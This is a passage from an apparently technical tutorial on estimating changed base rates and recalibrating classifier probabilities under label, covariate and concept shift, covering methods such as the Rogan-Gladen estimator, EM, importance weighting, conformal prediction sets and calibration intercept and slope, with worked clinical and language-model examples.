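More often, the user has only unlabelled cases from the target domain, such as messages or X-rays for which nobody has recorded the right answer. The two main ways to estimate the base rate from them both assume label shift.

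### Counting flags and allowing for errors

Suppose a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 8.4% of a population. The flags include false alarms and leave out the cases the test missed, so 8.4% is not the base rate. Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence and showed how to adjust it.

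If nobody were ill, the test would flag 5% of people, and if everybody were ill, it would flag 90%. Between these extremes, the flag rate rises in a straight line with the base rate *b*:

flag rate = false positive rate + *b* × (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Solving for *b* gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

*b* = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

If a test flags 90% of ill people and 5% of healthy people, and it flags 8.4% of a new population, the base rate in that population is (0.084 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.04, or 4%. Of every 1,000 people, the test flags 36 who are ill and 48 who are healthy.

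In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues apply the formula to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections, a sensitivity of 94.1%, and had wrongly given a positive result for one of 32 uninfected people, a false positive rate of 3.1%. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%.

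The standard error of this estimate is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. About a fifth of the variance comes from the size of the survey, and nearly all the rest comes from the validation study having only 32 uninfected people. If none of them had tested positive, the estimate would have been 5.7%, and if two had, it would have been negative.

A negative estimate means that the test flagged fewer people than its assumed false positive rate would produce in a population with no cases. Chance can cause this in small samples, but a negative estimate can also be a sign that the error rates measured in the validation study do not apply to the new population. Edwards and colleagues consider the lack of suitable error rates perhaps the largest barrier to using the estimator.

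The test must also be reasonably good at separating the two groups, because the formula divides chance error in the flag rate by the difference between sensitivity and the false positive rate. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, an error of one point in the flag rate becomes 1.2 points in the base rate. With 60% and 50%, it becomes ten points. If the two rates are equal, the flags contain no information about the base rate.

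*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) brought this approach to modern machine learning. In the paper's example, a hospital trains a pneumonia model in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease, and in January the model predicts pneumonia in 5% of patients. The true rate may be even higher, since a model trained when pneumonia was rare will tend to miss doubtful cases. The paper's method, black-box shift estimation, handles any number of classes. It uses the model's confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each label to cases of each true class. The share of target cases that receive a given label equals the sum, over all true classes, of the class's base rate times the rate at which the model gives that label to cases in the class. This gives one equation per label and one unknown base rate per class,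 so the analyst can solve for the base rates by inverting the matrix.

With two classes, ill and healthy, the equations for the earlier test are:

0.084 = 0.90 × *b* + 0.05 × (1 − *b*)

0.916 = 0.10 × *b* + 0.95 × (1 − *b*)

The first equation is the one behind the Rogan-Gladen estimator, and the second is redundant because everyone without a flag is the remainder. The two methods are therefore the same when there are two classes. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had published a form of the estimator as early as 1966. Lipton and colleagues added a proof that the estimates approach the true base rates as the samples grow, a bound on the error, and a test for whether the base rates have changed. Under label shift with an invertible matrix, the base rates have changed if and only if the model now predicts labels in different proportions, which an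 analyst can check without new labels.

The method doesn't use the model's probabilities, so the model can be biased or badly calibrated. It only requires that the model's error rates are known, carry over to the target domain, and differ enough between the classes.

### Expectation maximisation

Counting flags discards information, because a case at 51% and a case at 99% both count as one flag. Saerens and colleagues proposed a method that uses the probabilities themselves. It is an application of expectation maximisation (EM), a general procedure for estimating something when part of the data is missing. Here the missing part is the labels. The method has four steps:

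1. Take the source base rate as a first guess at the target base rate.
2. Correct the probability of every target case for the current guess, using the odds correction.
3. Average the corrected probabilities, and make this average the new guess.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the guess stops changing.

Suppose a model with a source base rate of 50% gives four target cases probabilities of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2.

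| Round | Guess | Corrected probabilities | Average (next guess) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.80, 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.73, 0.31, 0.14, 0.14 | 0.330 |
| 3 | 0.330 | 0.66, 0.25, 0.11, 0.11 | 0.283 |
| 4 | 0.283 | 0.61, 0.21, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.181 | 0.47, 0.13, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.176 |
| End | 0.155 | 0.42, 0.11, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.155 |

In the first round, the guess equals the source base rate, so the correction changes nothing and the average is 40%. The four probabilities still assume that half of all cases are positive, which pulls their average up towards 50%, so another round is needed. If the base rate were 40%, we would expect the corrected probabilities to average 40%, but they average only 33%. A guess of 33% also differs from the average of its corrected probabilities. The procedure ends at about 15.5%, the only base rate between 0% and 100% that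 equals the average of the probabilities corrected for it.

This is also the maximum likelihood estimate, the base rate that makes the observed cases most probable. Saerens and colleagues warned that EM could stop at a lower peak of the likelihood, but Alexandari and colleagues later proved that the log-likelihood is concave, so there are no lower peaks and EM reaches the maximum.

Four cases are far too few for a reliable estimate. Saerens and colleagues describe a likelihood ratio test for whether the base rate has changed. In the example, the cases are only 1.33 times as probable at a base rate of 15.5% as at 50%. The test statistic is twice the logarithm of that ratio, or 0.58, which is below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level with two classes. The same four probabilities repeated over 28 cases would give a significant result.

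The test is useful because an unnecessary correction can slightly reduce accuracy. In the artificial task that Saerens and colleagues used, correcting with EM when the base rate had not changed reduced accuracy from 87.0% to 86.9%. The test, applied to 1,000 cases at a time, detected every real shift of ten points or more and gave no false alarms in ten runs.

They also compared EM with inverting the error rates, this time on three sets of medical records as well as the artificial task. As before, they trained the networks on equal numbers of each class and tested them on cases where one class was rarer.

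| Data | True base rate | Estimate from error rates | Estimate from EM | Accuracy, no correction | Accuracy, error rates | Accuracy, EM | Accuracy, true base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 10% | 18.1% | 14.7% | 90.1% | 93.1% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| Diabetes | 20% | 31.3% | 24.8% | 67.4% | 74.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 20% | 26.2% | 18.0% | 91.3% | 92.1% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
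| Liver disease | 20% | 21.5% | 24.6% | 68.0% | 75.5% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

EM came closer than the other method to the true base rate on every dataset except the liver data. The difference had little effect on accuracy, and both methods achieved more than half of the improvement possible with the true base rate. Most estimates were too close to 50%, the base rate in the networks' training data.

### Why EM needs a calibrated classifier

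EM averages the model's probabilities, so any systematic error in them biases its estimate of the base rate. Suppose the four cases in the example were typical of the source domain, where half of all cases are positive. The base rate has not shifted, but the model's probabilities average 40% when they should average 50%. EM would still estimate a base rate near 15.5%, far below the true 50%.

Alexandari and colleagues proved that, with enough data, EM estimates no shift in an unshifted population only if the source base rate supplied to it equals the model's average prediction in the source domain. They therefore use that average as the source base rate instead of the share of positive labels. If the source base rate in the example is set to 40%, the first correction changes nothing, the average stays at 40%, and EM correctly estimates no shift. The model's probabilities are still too low,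 however, because this remedy only keeps EM from counting the bias as a shift.

Removing the bias requires recalibration on labelled cases from the source domain. Temperature scaling divides the model's scores by one number, which often leaves the average probability of a class too high or too low. Alexandari and colleagues used bias-corrected temperature scaling, which also adds a separate constant for each class. With two classes, this is Platt scaling. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) notes that adding the constants alone is not enough when a model is already miscalibrated without any shift.

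In the full procedure, an analyst recalibrates the model on labelled source cases that were not used for training, averages its recalibrated predictions to obtain the source base rate, runs EM on the unlabelled target cases, and applies the odds correction. In tests on images of digits, everyday objects and retinas, Alexandari and colleagues found that EM with bias-corrected calibration outperformed both black-box shift estimation and a later refinement of it. Black-box shift estimation had seemed safer for modern neural networks because their probabilities are often poorly calibrated.

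Some kinds of miscalibration harm EM more than others. In a simulation with 150 classes, Iqbal and colleagues distorted a perfect classifier's probabilities and measured the error in EM's base-rate estimate as the share of cases that would have to change class for it to match the true base rates. With no correction, the error was 36%. EM reduced it to 7% with perfect or overconfident probabilities, 8% when the probabilities favoured some classes, and 9% when they were underconfident. EM can therefore estimate base rates fairly well from miscalibrated probabilities, though it does not fix the miscalibration.

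*Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) uses old labelled cases and the estimated new base rate to estimate how badly calibrated the model is in the target domain. It weights each old case by the new base rate of its class divided by the old one. In the old clinic's high-risk group, 12 of 15 patients were ill. If the base rate falls from 20% to 2%, each ill patient counts as 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.1 and each healthy patient as 0.98 / 0.80 = 1.225. The weighted group contains 1.2 ill patients and 3.7 healthy ones, so about 25% are ill. This matches the frequency in the new clinic, where the uncorrected model would still predict 80%. Popordanoska and colleagues tested several ways of estimating the weights on one set of images and got the best results from a refined version of black-box shift estimation. EM with bias-corrected calibration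 did worse, so it is not the best choice for every purpose.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) describes a way to estimate the new base rates by counting predicted labels. The method first counts the labels of the cases about which the model is most confident, and uses each class's share as a starting estimate. It then goes through the remaining cases from most to least confident, correcting each for the current estimate, adding its most likely label to the count, and updating the estimate. Finally, it corrects every case with the resulting base rates and counts the labels again. The method needs only the most likely label to be right after correction, whereas EM needs every probability to be right. On two standard image datasets, it consistently gave better estimates than EM across several kinds of calibration and sizes of shift.

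But because the method counts labels, it assumes that the classifier makes few mistakes, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Classifiers of handwritten digits can meet this condition, but many medical models can't. The method would fail on Model A from the clinic, whose most confident predictions are all "healthy". The starting estimate of the base rate would be zero, and every later correction would keep it there. Inverting Model A's error rates would recover the correct 2%, because that calculation accounts for the patients the model misses.

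### Typed decision models under simulated shifts

EM needs a source base rate, but a general-purpose model used without training on the task does not have one. Iqbal and colleagues examined this problem in October 2026 with typed decision models, which take a text and a list of options written by the user and return a probability for each option without generating text. They tested Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026 that its vendor describes as calibrated, and two open models, Tev1-4B and Nimble-9B. For comparison, they also tested the language models that the open ones are based on and two classifiers trained on labelled examples of each task, the stronger of which was DeBERTa-v3-large.

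Two of the five tasks were sorting requests to virtual assistants (CLINC150, with 150 kinds of request, and HWU64, with 64). The other three were judging the sentiment of financial news (FPB), identifying hate speech (HateXplain), and sorting questions by the type of answer they call for (TREC-6). For the assistant requests, each model chose among 18 to 22 options that always included the right one.

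To simulate a shift, Iqbal and colleagues drew random class frequencies centred on those in the training data, then resampled the test examples to match. A setting controlled how far the drawn frequencies were from the training frequencies. The shifts they call moderate were often substantial. In a related simulation with three classes, such shifts moved an average of 28% of cases from one class to another. Resampling raises the ECE slightly even when the frequencies stay the same, so they measured each change in ECE against a resampled set with no shift.

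The table shows the ECE before any shift and the average change over 200 shifts of each size.

| Task | Jev, no shift | Moderate shift | Strong shift | DeBERTa, no shift | Moderate shift | Strong shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 0.007 | +0.001 | +0.005 | 0.013 | 0 | +0.002 |
| HWU64 | 0.036 | +0.002 | +0.015 | 0.030 | +0.002 | +0.010 |
| FPB | 0.095 | +0.002 | +0.008 | 0.111 | 0 | +0.001 |
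| HateXplain | 0.279 | −0.010 | +0.025 | 0.141 | −0.002 | +0.007 |
| TREC-6 | 0.042 | +0.014 | +0.024 | 0.021 | +0.003 | +0.004 |

Even the strong shifts added less error, on average, than the two models already had. Jev was not much more sensitive to the shifts than DeBERTa, the trained classifier. In the main test, which used 50 moderate shifts chosen in advance, Jev's ECE grew significantly more than DeBERTa's only on financial news, where the difference was 0.017. Averaged over 2,000 shifts, that difference fell to 0.004.

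Single shifts can have much larger effects than these averages. Because the draws were centred on the original frequencies, shifts towards classes that are hard for a model tend to offset shifts towards easy ones. Iqbal and colleagues also set each model's confidence threshold to accept 80% of cases before the shift, and measured the error rate among accepted cases. On average, moderate shifts raised this error rate by at most 2.3 percentage points for any model. The worst single shift raised it by 22 points for Jev on hate speech and by 35 points for Qwen3.5-4B, one of the base models, on financial news. A bank faces one particular shift after an outage, so the average is a poor guide to its risk.

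Iqbal and colleagues replaced the missing source base rate with an implicit prior, the model's average prediction over unlabelled examples from before the shift. Alexandari and colleagues recommend this quantity for trained models. It can differ greatly from the true class frequencies. Jev gave neutral financial news an average probability of 41%, although 59.5% of the examples were neutral. All three typed decision models gave hate speech an average probability between 44% and 58%, although only 31% of the posts were hate speech.

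EM with the implicit prior reduced Jev's ECE under moderate shift by 0.027 on financial news (95% interval 0.016 to 0.037) and by 0.018 on hate speech. Jev was worst calibrated on these two tasks, and the effect on the other three was not statistically significant. EM hardly changed the ECE on either task when there was no shift, so the improvement came from correcting the shift rather than Jev's existing bias.

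Giving EM the true source frequencies made calibration worse. On financial news, it raised Jev's average ECE under shift from 0.107 to 0.172, whereas the implicit prior reduced it to 0.089. As in the example with four cases, EM treats the model's bias as a shift. The source rate for neutral news is about 60%, but the model's predictions average 41%, so EM pushes the probabilities further in the wrong direction. The true frequencies increased the error of every untrained model on both of these tasks.

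Another label-free method did much worse. It measures a model's bias by giving it inputs without content, such as an empty text or "N/A", then divides the model's later probabilities by the ones it gave for those inputs. On financial news, this raised Jev's ECE under shift from 0.107 to 0.472.

Recalibration on labelled examples from before the shift reduced the error far more than EM alone did. The next table gives each method's average ECE under moderate shift. The "True target rates" column shows a correction that uses the shifted data's actual frequencies, which a real user would not have.

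| Model and task | No correction | EM alone | True target rates | Temperature scaling | Bias-corrected scaling, then EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, financial news | 0.107 | 0.089 | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.038 |
| Nimble-9B, financial news | 0.271 | 0.243 | 0.101 | 0.132 | 0.035 |
| DeBERTa, financial news | 0.114 | 0.108 | 0.103 | 0.056 | 0.058 |
| Jev, hate speech | 0.271 | 0.254 | 0.183 | 0.100 | 0.071 |
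| Nimble-9B, hate speech | 0.325 | 0.306 | 0.213 | 0.110 | 0.069 |
| DeBERTa, hate speech | 0.140 | 0.116 | 0.097 | 0.066 | 0.037 |

In every row, a calibrated model with an estimated base rate did better than a miscalibrated model with the exact one. For Jev on hate speech, knowing the true target rates reduced the ECE by about a third, while bias-corrected scaling followed by EM reduced it by about three quarters. The latter method used labeled examples from the source domain, 775 for financial news and 1,921 for hate speech. Iqbal and colleagues attribute most of the gain to removing miscalibration present before the shift. They did not test bias-corrected scaling without EM, so EM's contribution to the last column is unknown.

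There is also a theoretical case for calibrating in the source domain first. In *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, Sun, Song and Hero (2023) analyzed how many target labels a user needs when only a few are available. By their analysis, cutting the mean squared error of the probabilities to a hundredth of its current value takes about 1,000 times as many target labels if the user recalibrates from scratch, but about 100 times as many if the user starts with a calibrated model and uses the labels only to adjust for the base rate.

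No base-rate correction can fix some of Jev's errors, because it gave the correct answer a probability of exactly zero in 0.4% to 7% of test cases, most often on hate speech. The simulated shifts were also a favourable test for EM, because Iqbal and colleagues resampled existing examples, so the texts within each class stayed the same. After a real outage, customers may also start to word their complaints differently.

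## When more than the base rate changes

A clinic sees 1,000 patients a month, 100 of whom have a disease. Fever occurs in 60% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, so 150 patients have a fever, and 40% of those are ill. One month, 300 patients have a fever. The table compares three possible explanations for the increase with an ordinary month.

| Explanation | Ill | Ill with fever | Healthy with fever | Chance of illness given fever |
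|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 100 | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| The disease has spread (label shift) | 400 | 240 | 60 | 80% |
| A harmless virus gives healthy people a fever (concept shift) | 100 | 60 | 240 | 20% |
| People with a fever visit the clinic more readily (covariate shift) | 153 | 120 | 180 | 40% |

All three explanations produce the same unlabelled records, 300 patients with a fever and 700 without. EM and black-box shift estimation would therefore estimate a base rate of 40% in each case, and the odds correction would raise a feverish patient's probability of illness from 40% to 80%. If the virus is responsible, the true probability is 20%, so the corrected figure is further off than the uncorrected 40%.

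In the spring of 2020, a similar problem led the University of Michigan's hospital to switch off a widely used alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the alarm was giving spurious alerts because the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

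Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the same model's alerts across those hospitals. From three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, the share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Losing healthier patients could raise the share of patients with alerts, but not the number of alerts, which rose by 43%. Wong and colleagues did not check how many alerts were correct, so the higher number could reflect more serious illness or more false alarms.

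### What unlabelled data cannot show

A label-free method uses labelled source cases and unlabelled target cases. If two explanations fit those data equally well but imply different correct probabilities, the method gives the same answer under both, so it is wrong under at least one. Collecting more unlabelled cases does not help, because both explanations imply the same distribution for those cases.

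Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general form of this limit in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even someone who knows the source distribution and the distribution of target inputs exactly can work out an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if an assumption about the shift leaves only one possible *p*(*y* | *x*) for the target. In their example, the same data fit both covariate shift and label shift, but every classifier's error rate differs between the two. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives another example, in which source and target differ only in how the cases are labelled.

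The limit is on what label-free methods can guarantee, but they often work in practice. Garg and colleagues' method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source cases above it equals the model's accuracy on source data. It then estimates target accuracy as the share of target cases above the same threshold. Across many image and text datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Garg and colleagues note that it must still fail under some shifts.

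The ambiguity remains even when the target base rate is known. Tasche recalibrated a credit model with 17 rating grades in eight ways for a rise in the default rate from 1% to 5%. Seven of the methods produced probabilities that averaged 5%, or very nearly, but they distributed the risk differently among borrowers. Tasche then compared the averages of the probabilities' square roots, a simple substitute for the formulas that set how much capital a bank must hold. The highest was 45% above the lowest, for the same borrowers and overall default rate.

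### When to assume label shift, and how to refute it

Knowing whether the outcome causes the inputs or the reverse can justify an assumption that unlabelled data cannot. A disease causes its symptoms regardless of how many people have it, so label shift is a reasonable assumption during an outbreak. If the inputs cause the outcome, as smoking and high blood pressure cause heart attacks, covariate shift is the more natural assumption.

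Many models use both kinds of input. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a lung cancer model that might use smoking, which causes the disease; signs of infection on an X-ray, which the disease causes; and marks that technicians put on the X-ray, which vary by hospital. Neither assumption fits all three inputs. Label shift can also fail even when the label causes the input, as it does when the harmless virus adds a second cause of fever. For language models, the question and the model together determine whether an answer is correct, so there is little causal reason to expect pure label shift when the questions get harder.

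Lipton and colleagues point out that label-shift methods also need source examples of every class that occurs in the target domain. For example, reweighting records from before 2020 could not have produced a COVID-19 class.

Unlabelled data can sometimes refute label shift but can't confirm it. Under label shift, as *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) explains, the target cases are a mixture of the same classes as before in new proportions. The share of the clinic's patients with a fever must then lie between 10% and 60%. The observed 30% does, but a second symptom allows a stricter test. Suppose 70% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones have a cough. If the disease has spread to 40% of patients, 34% should be coughing. If the extra fevers come from a virus that causes no cough, the share coughing will still be 16%. The fevers would then imply a base rate of 40% and the coughs 10%,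 which rules out label shift. No test of this kind would detect a virus with exactly the same symptoms as the disease.

With some labels from the target domain, an analyst can also check whether the AUROC has changed, since by Tasche's criterion label shift leaves it unchanged. Fever alone has an AUROC of 0.75 in an ordinary month. It stays the same if the disease has spread, but falls to 0.67 with the virus and rises to 0.79 if feverish people visit more readily.

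A weaker version of the check needs no labels. It treats the corrected probabilities as true and calculates the AUROC they imply. A patient at 80%, for example, counts as 0.8 of an ill patient and 0.2 of a healthy one. In Tasche's credit example, the source AUROC was 0.802, but the label-shift correction implied 0.930. The corrected probabilities also averaged 6% instead of the required 5%. Either discrepancy rules out label shift, which Tasche had deliberately violated by choosing a target population that was not a mixture of the source classes. If the base rate comes from EM, the average always matches, so only the AUROC can show a problem. In the clinic, the implied AUROC would be 0.75 whatever the cause of the fevers, so this version would not detect the virus.

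### Importance weighting under covariate shift

Importance weighting corrects the mix of cases under covariate shift by giving each source case the weight *p*(*x*) in the target domain divided by *p*(*x*) in the source domain.

Suppose 10% of the people in a city's health records are over 70, compared with 50% in a retirement town. Each older person in the city's records gets a weight of 5, and each younger person a weight of 0.56. If a model makes mistakes on 30% of older people and 10% of younger ones, its error rate in the city is 12%. Weighting the records gives 20%, the correct rate for the town, without using any labels from the town. An analyst can use the same weights to refit a calibration map.

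When there are many inputs, analysts usually estimate the weights by training a classifier to distinguish source cases from target cases. If there are equal numbers of each, a case's weight is the odds that it comes from the target domain. *Doubly robust estimators for generalizing treatment effects on survival outcomes* applies such weights to clinical trials and warns that the method requires a correct model of the weights and that its results can be highly unstable where source cases are rare.

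The instability grows as records from people over 70 become rarer. If 100 of the 1,000 city records come from people over 70, the weighted sample is about as informative as 360 equally weighted records. If only ten do, each of those gets a weight of 50, and the sample is about as informative as 40 equally weighted records. If none do, weighting cannot make up for their absence. Importance weighting also cannot detect a change in the chance of the outcome. The clinic would give each feverish patient in its old records a weight of 2 and conclude that 40% of feverish patients are ill, whether or not the virus had arrived.

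### Preparing for domains not yet seen

Estimating the weights requires inputs from the target domain, which a developer may not have before release. Wald and colleagues suggest calibrating a model in each of several training domains at once. If patients given a 90% probability are ill 85% of the time in one hospital and 95% in another, the model probably relies on something whose relationship to the disease varies between hospitals, such as the technicians' marks.

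A proven guarantee covers a simple case, a linear classifier whose inputs are normally distributed within each class. Some inputs are spurious, meaning their relationship to the outcome changes between domains. If the classifier is calibrated in more than twice as many domains as there are spurious inputs, and the domains are not related in certain exceptional ways, it must give those inputs zero weight. It is then also calibrated in every new domain of the same kind.

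The theorem assumes the same base rate in every domain because, as the odds correction shows, every probability between 0% and 100% has to change with the base rate. Only a perfect predictor could therefore be calibrated in two domains that differ by pure label shift. A second theorem, for predicting a quantity instead of a class, allows the average outcome to vary between domains, but only through causes included in the model's inputs.

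The experiments went beyond the theory's simple setting. On tissue images from a hospital not used in training, a model trained in the ordinary way detected tumours with 66.7% accuracy. An isotonic map fitted to minimise the error in the worst training domain raised this to 71.2%, and further training with a penalty for miscalibration in each domain raised it to 75.8%. These accuracy figures do not directly show whether the probabilities were calibrated at the new hospital. Wald and colleagues regard their theorems as motivation for the method rather than a full justification.

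Multicalibration requires calibration within many overlapping groups of cases from a single source domain. *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) describes the usual procedure. An auditing algorithm searches a chosen class of functions of the inputs and predictions for the one most correlated with the model's errors. The procedure then adjusts the predictions to reduce that correlation and repeats until no function in the class has a correlation with the errors above a set tolerance.

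Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that this also prepares a model for unknown covariate shifts. Let *f*(*x*) be the prediction and *w*(*x*) the importance weight for some future target domain. Under covariate shift:

average prediction in target − base rate in target = source average of *w*(*x*) × (*f*(*x*) − *y*)

If *w* belongs to the audited class, the procedure has already made the right-hand side small, even though the target domain was unknown. Suppose the yearly risk of a heart attack is 11% for people over 70 and 1% for everyone else. A model that predicts 2% for everyone is calibrated in the city, but the true average in the retirement town is 6%. A model audited by age group would predict the correct average in a town with any mix of ages, though it could still fail in a town that differed in some way the audit didn't cover.

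*HappyMap* (2023) summarises Kim and colleagues' guarantee as accuracy competitive with that of the best weighting function in the audited class. The guarantee covers averages such as the base rate. *Multi-CATE* (2024) applies the idea to estimates of how treatment effects vary between patients, and Ye and Li extend it to several source domains and to calibration within groups in nearby target domains. Ye and Li's results depend on how well the audited functions can represent the importance weights. They also found that too many rounds of adjustment can make predictions less accurate, so the procedure needs to stop early. None of these results covers the clinic's virus, because they all assume covariate shift.

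### Prediction sets and exchangeable data

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels instead of a probability, and guarantees that the set contains the true label with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. An analyst takes 99 labelled cases that were not used in training, scores how poorly the model's output fits each case's true label, and finds the 90th smallest score. For a new case, the set includes every label whose score is no higher than this 90th score.

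The guarantee holds even if the model is bad, but it requires exchangeable data, meaning every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. The score of the new case's true label is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of falling within the first 90. After a shift, high scores may be more common among new cases than old ones, in which case the ranks are no longer equally likely.

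Podkopaev and Ramdas showed this in a simulation with three classes, whose shares changed from 10%, 60% and 30% to 30%, 20% and 50%. Ordinary prediction sets contained the true label less often than required. Weighting each old case by the ratio of its class's new share to its old share restored the guarantee. The guarantee is exact if these ratios are known, and holds in the limit of large samples if the user estimates them consistently.

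Another solution under label shift is to set a separate threshold for each class. Cases within a class are still exchangeable, so each class keeps its 90% coverage at any base rate, with no need to estimate the new one. This guarantee also fails when the cases within a class change. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) construct pairs of target populations that have identical unlabelled inputs but need different thresholds. Any label-free rule that reaches the required coverage in both populations must return needlessly large sets in one.

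Han and colleagues address this by labelling some target cases. To guarantee 90% coverage for each of ten classes, with 95% confidence that all ten reach it, their method needs at least 57 labelled cases per class before it can exclude any label. Halving the permitted error in the thresholds takes about four times as many labelled cases.

### Moving a threshold for abstaining

A related method lets a language model abstain when its confidence is below a threshold. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) used labelled questions to set the threshold so that, with 95% confidence, at most 10% of the answers given would be wrong. They then applied thresholds set on MMLU-Pro, which has difficult exam questions with up to ten options, to ARC Challenge, which has easier science questions with four.

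The borrowed thresholds were too cautious. With them, Llama-3.1-8B answered 29% of the ARC questions, compared with 70% under a threshold set on ARC itself, and two other small models answered none. The next table shows the share Llama answered when Salem and colleagues also had labelled ARC questions.

| Threshold set on | No ARC labels | 25 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro only | 29% | 29% | 29% | 29% | 29% |
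| MMLU-Pro, with importance weights | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Both sets pooled | 29% | 33% | 34% | 36% | 42% |
| ARC only | 0% | 0% | 28% | 56% | 70% |

With 100 or more labels, discarding the old data worked better than pooling it with the new. Twenty-five labels were too few because even if all 25 answers are correct, the upper bound on the error rate is 11%. The bound falls below 10% only after at least 29 correct answers in a row.

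Salem and colleagues also tried to transfer thresholds between two sets of open trivia questions, and the models answered no questions under any strategy. The researchers conclude that the two sets are incompatible. But the models also answered no questions when the threshold was set on 500 labelled questions from the target set, so the result doesn't show that the transfer caused the failure.

A threshold can be too lax when it is used on a harder mix of cases than it was set on. Salem and colleagues set one on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard ARC questions, then raised the share of hard questions to half. For Qwen3-4B, the error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials, compared with 11% of trials when the mix did not change. Setting a separate threshold for each level of difficulty eliminated these failures. The levels came from the model's own confidence, so Salem and colleagues repeated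 the test with levels based on another model's confidence. A single threshold still failed in 31% of trials.

The old threshold performed worse when the prompt changed than when the questions changed. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen to reason step by step, 20% of the answers that passed the old threshold were wrong. A new threshold reduced this to 7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67% to 36%. The questions and their correct answers were the same, so the failure came from a change in what a given confidence score meant.

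### When the ranking fails too

Recalibration can help only if the scores still distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with systems that look up medical documents only when a language model's confidence is low, using Qwen2.5-32B and 500 questions from each of three sets.

| Questions | Accuracy without documents | Change with documents | AUROC of confidence |
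|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 72.2% | +2.4 points | 0.781 |
| General health and biology | 80.8% | −1.4 points | 0.891 |
| Specialist medicine | 14.8% | +11.2 points | 0.506 |

Documents helped most on the specialist questions, but the model's confidence was almost useless there for deciding when to retrieve them. The AUROC on those questions was 0.28 lower than on the licensing exam, while chance alone would typically move it by about 0.04. By Tasche's criterion, the shift from the exam to the specialist questions was not label shift.

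She and her colleagues tried several corrections, including importance weighting and methods that use only the ranks of the scores. The best reached an AUROC of 0.507. Correcting for the base rate would have left the AUROC at 0.506. At best, it could have produced a model like the clinic's Model C, which is calibrated but can't rank cases. Importance weighting also reduced the AUROC on the general questions from 0.891 to 0.160.

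Guessing explains part of the failure. The specialist questions have ten options, so a model that knew 5% of the answers and guessed the rest would get nearly 15% right, and almost two thirds of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. Even a confidence score that perfectly separated the answers it knew from its guesses would have an AUROC of only about 0.68.

Guessing matters less for the five larger models, which She and colleagues tested on 200 questions from each set using the models' stated confidence. The most accurate, Qwen3.7-Plus, answered 57.5% of the specialist questions correctly, but its AUROC fell from 0.869 on the licensing exam to 0.614. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 41% correctly with an AUROC of 0.408, so it tended to be more confident when it was wrong. She and colleagues recommend retrieving documents for every question unless someone has checked the model's confidence in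 the target domain. For Qwen2.5-32B on the specialist questions, no confidence threshold did better than retrieving every time.

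## Recalibrating with labels from the new setting

Labels from the target domain can distinguish shifts that look identical in unlabelled data. Suppose the clinic with 300 feverish patients waits for the diagnoses of 30 of them. It should find that about 24 have the disease if the disease has spread, 12 if people are visiting more readily, and 6 if a harmless virus has arrived. Medicine has the most experience with such labels, because hospitals often adopt risk models built elsewhere and later learn what happened to their own patients.

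### The calibration intercept and slope

The standard method is logistic recalibration:

new log-odds = *a* + *b* × old log-odds

An analyst fits a logistic regression to target patients with known outcomes, using the old model's log-odds as the only input. This is the same map as Platt scaling. If the old probabilities are right for the new patients, the calibration intercept *a* is 0 and the calibration slope *b* is 1. The fitted values therefore show both what is wrong with the model and how to adjust it.

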